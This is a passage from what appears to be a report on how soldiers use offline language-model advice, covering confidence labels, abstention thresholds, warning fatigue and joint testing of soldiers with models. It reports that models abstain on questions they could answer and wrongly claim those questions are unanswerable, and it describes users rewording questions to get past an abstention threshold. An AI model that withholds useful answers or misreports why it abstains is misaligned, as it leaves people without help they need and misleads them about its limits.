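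In this experiment, "high confidence" meant that the adviser had been tested extensively, and "low confidence" meant that testing was still under way. Neither label rated the particular answer. Cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of high-confidence trials and 4.6% of low-confidence ones, while civilians changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both. The paper's summary table gives higher overall switching rates for both groups, so the difference between the high- and low-confidence trials is more reliable than the percentages themselves.

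The cadets' response suggests that soldiers might pay attention to a notice saying how thoroughly a developer had tested the model. The labels couldn't have improved the cadets' accuracy here, because the advice was equally likely to be right under either one.

Across all trials, including those in which the AI's advice was right, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% and civilians in 9.0%. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimate 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. The cadets' training may explain part of the gap, but the two surveys were three years apart and the study cannot identify the cause.

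The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. These figures are probably too high, because they seem to include trials where the AI agreed with the participant's first answer and the participant kept it, which isn't a rejection. The analysis covers 516 cadet trials, which is roughly the total number of easy trials with AI advice.

The analysis covered only trials in which the cadets could check the advice against a clear picture. A medic with a doubtful dose may have nothing comparable to check it against. In one condition, cadets learned that their team could not reach them, which resembles a lost link. But they could not revise their answers in that condition, so it can't show how people respond to a missing answer. None of the other experiments discussed here tested withheld answers either.

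### Likelihood and confidence in intelligence reports

The cadets' label described the basis for the advice, not the chance that a particular answer was right. US intelligence analysts make a similar distinction. Under ICD 203, likelihood refers to an event or development, and confidence refers to the basis for the analyst's judgment, such as the quantity and quality of the sources. The directive gives two sets of words for likelihood.

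| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

Suppose an analyst has 30 years of river records, and a ford was passable on 60% of comparable days. The analyst can write with high confidence that the ford is likely to be passable tomorrow. If the only source were a traveler's old report, the estimate might still be 60%, but confidence would be low. New evidence could easily change the second estimate but would probably change the first very little.

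A language model might give "passable" a probability of 0.60 in both cases. That number mixes the river's unpredictability with the model's lack of knowledge, and it can depend on the wording of the prompt. It doesn't describe the sources, so a model that has read a thousand copies of the same wrong claim may give that claim a probability of 0.95.

Correcting the score with labelled questions brings it closer to the likelihood that the answer is right, which is different from the likelihood that the ford is passable. If the model writes "an attack is unlikely" and the software adds "90%", a soldier could read this as a 90% chance of no attack. It could also mean 90% confidence in the estimate that an attack is unlikely, which the table defines as a 20% to 45% chance. To avoid this confusion, ODNI forbids analysts to combine a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

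Borrowing the analysts' vocabulary wouldn't fully solve the problem. According to a National Intelligence University paper, the 2007 version of the directive never defined confidence levels, so analysts and agencies applied them inconsistently. The 2015 version lists what confidence may rest on but sets no criteria for "high" or "low".

A developer could show two separate lines on the screen. The first would give the corrected chance that the answer is right. The second would show whether a stored document supports the answer, how old that document is, and how many similar questions the developer used in testing. Soldiers would need to try this display before anyone could know whether it helps.

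### When most questions return nothing

Gemma-3-4B's coverage on school science was close to 30% under a 10% error limit. At 30% coverage, a unit that asks 20 questions a day would get about six answers and 14 blanks. Tasks that need several answers are affected more. If a repair depends on three separate facts and the blanks fall independently, the soldier gets all three 2.7% of the time (0.30³), compared with 61% at 85% coverage.

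What the blanks do to the final result depends on the soldier. Suppose a model would get 70 of 100 questions right if it answered everything. With a threshold, it answers 30, of which 27 are right. The 70 withheld answers then include 43 right ones. If the soldier has to decide those 70 cases alone, the totals are:

| Soldier's accuracy on the withheld questions | Right decisions | Wrong decisions |
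|---|---|---|
| 40% | 55 | 45 |
| 61% | 70 | 30 |
| 80% | 83 | 17 |

Withholding answers leads to more right decisions than showing them all only if the soldier is right more than 61% of the time on the withheld questions. Withholding is more attractive when the soldier can safely wait, because they then don't have to guess when an answer is missing.

Models also leave some questions blank when their answers would have been useful to the soldier. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) took questions on which models had chosen "Unknown" and ran them again without that option. The models got about 66% right, where guessing would give 50%. The earlier example, with a penalty of 10 for an error and 4 for a blank, had a threshold of 60%, so showing all of these answers would have been better than withholding them all.

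The models' explanations for abstaining were also poor. They attributed at least 94.6% of these abstentions to the question being unanswerable. If the laptop displayed that explanation, a soldier might waste time looking for a missing detail. A message such as "no answer above the safety threshold" would be more accurate.

Intelligence analysts are also tempted to stay silent. Under ICD 203, they should not avoid difficult judgments "in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". A developer who judges a model only by its selective risk rewards such avoidance, because the easiest way to reduce errors is to answer less.

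### Ignoring warnings and working around blanks

People may start to ignore warnings that are usually false. If we used Gemma3-12B's stated confidence to choose which tenth of its school science answers to flag, about nine in ten flagged answers would be right. If we instead used the option probabilities in Salem and colleagues' tests, about half the flagged answers would be wrong, so a soldier would have much more reason to keep reading the flags.

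These studies provide no direct evidence on warning fatigue, since most were short and none followed people through weeks of false alarms. The nearest evidence is a 2019 study of system accuracy by Yu and colleagues, cited by Nizri and colleagues. Trust grew with use when a system was at least 70% accurate. With less accurate systems, trust fell and people relied more on their own judgment.

How that finding applies to abstention depends on whether soldiers count blanks as failures. A system that answers 30% of questions and gets 90% of those right gives a correct answer to only 27% of all questions. A soldier who counts every blank as a failure might soon stop using the laptop.

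Operators can also rely too heavily on a system when they see too few of its failures. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more errors from overreliance when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, draws on similar work to argue that reliable systems can be dangerous because their users stop paying attention. Occasional missing answers might therefore keep soldiers alert, but that doesn't justify adding false warnings.

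Soldiers could also get around a blank by rewording the question until the model answers. If each new wording had an independent 30% chance of passing the threshold, a soldier would have a 66% chance of getting an answer within three attempts and an 83% chance within five. The model would then be answering a question on which it had already scored below the threshold, and the developer's risk certificate was based on one attempt per question. Software could treat rewordings as the same question if it recognized them.

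Teaching operators what a blank means might reduce this behavior. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) treats servicemembers' trust in the technology as a separate challenge from buying it, and recommends teaching them to use AI with "earned confidence rather than reflexive doubt". Daniels also recommends testing systems against battlefield conditions that were absent from the systems' training.

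### Judging the soldier and model together

These results support testing the soldier and the model as a team. In a broader argument about military command, Pfaff would judge people, software and procedures by how they work together, as soldiers already judge a combat unit. A model with a mediocre score might still serve a mechanic who can check its answers in seconds, while a more accurate model might do harm if its users stop checking.

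A team can also do worse than its model alone. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw an AI's answers reached 49.8% accuracy, although they had been told the AI was historically right about 76% of the time. Explanations did not improve accuracy. People who were more confident beforehand were less likely to accept advice that contradicted them. The published statistics imply only about 27 participants, but the gap is large enough to show why testing the model alone can mislead a buyer.

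An acceptance test could give three groups of soldiers the same questions, with no network connection. One group would have no model, one would see every answer the model gives, and one would see only answers that score above the threshold. Testers would count right decisions, wrong decisions and delays. They should include questions that soldiers can check by looking and questions that they can't, and report the results for each kind separately.

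The soldier adds little on the second kind. If a person has only the score to judge whether an answer is right, they can do no better than follow the best rule for using it, and software can do that more consistently. Li and Steyvers created this situation by making the dot counts in their visual task identical, so participants had only the AI's confidence to go on. With the three scores that rose with accuracy, people ended at 86% to 88%, while an ideal rule would have reached 97%.

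Plans and predictions are even harder to check. Pfaff points out that a plan can fail even if it was the best one available, or succeed despite bad reasoning. Pfaff proposes that commanders and staff keep comparing their understanding with events and revise it when the two diverge. That can work for a plan that unfolds over days, but it can't help a medic who must choose a dose before getting any feedback.
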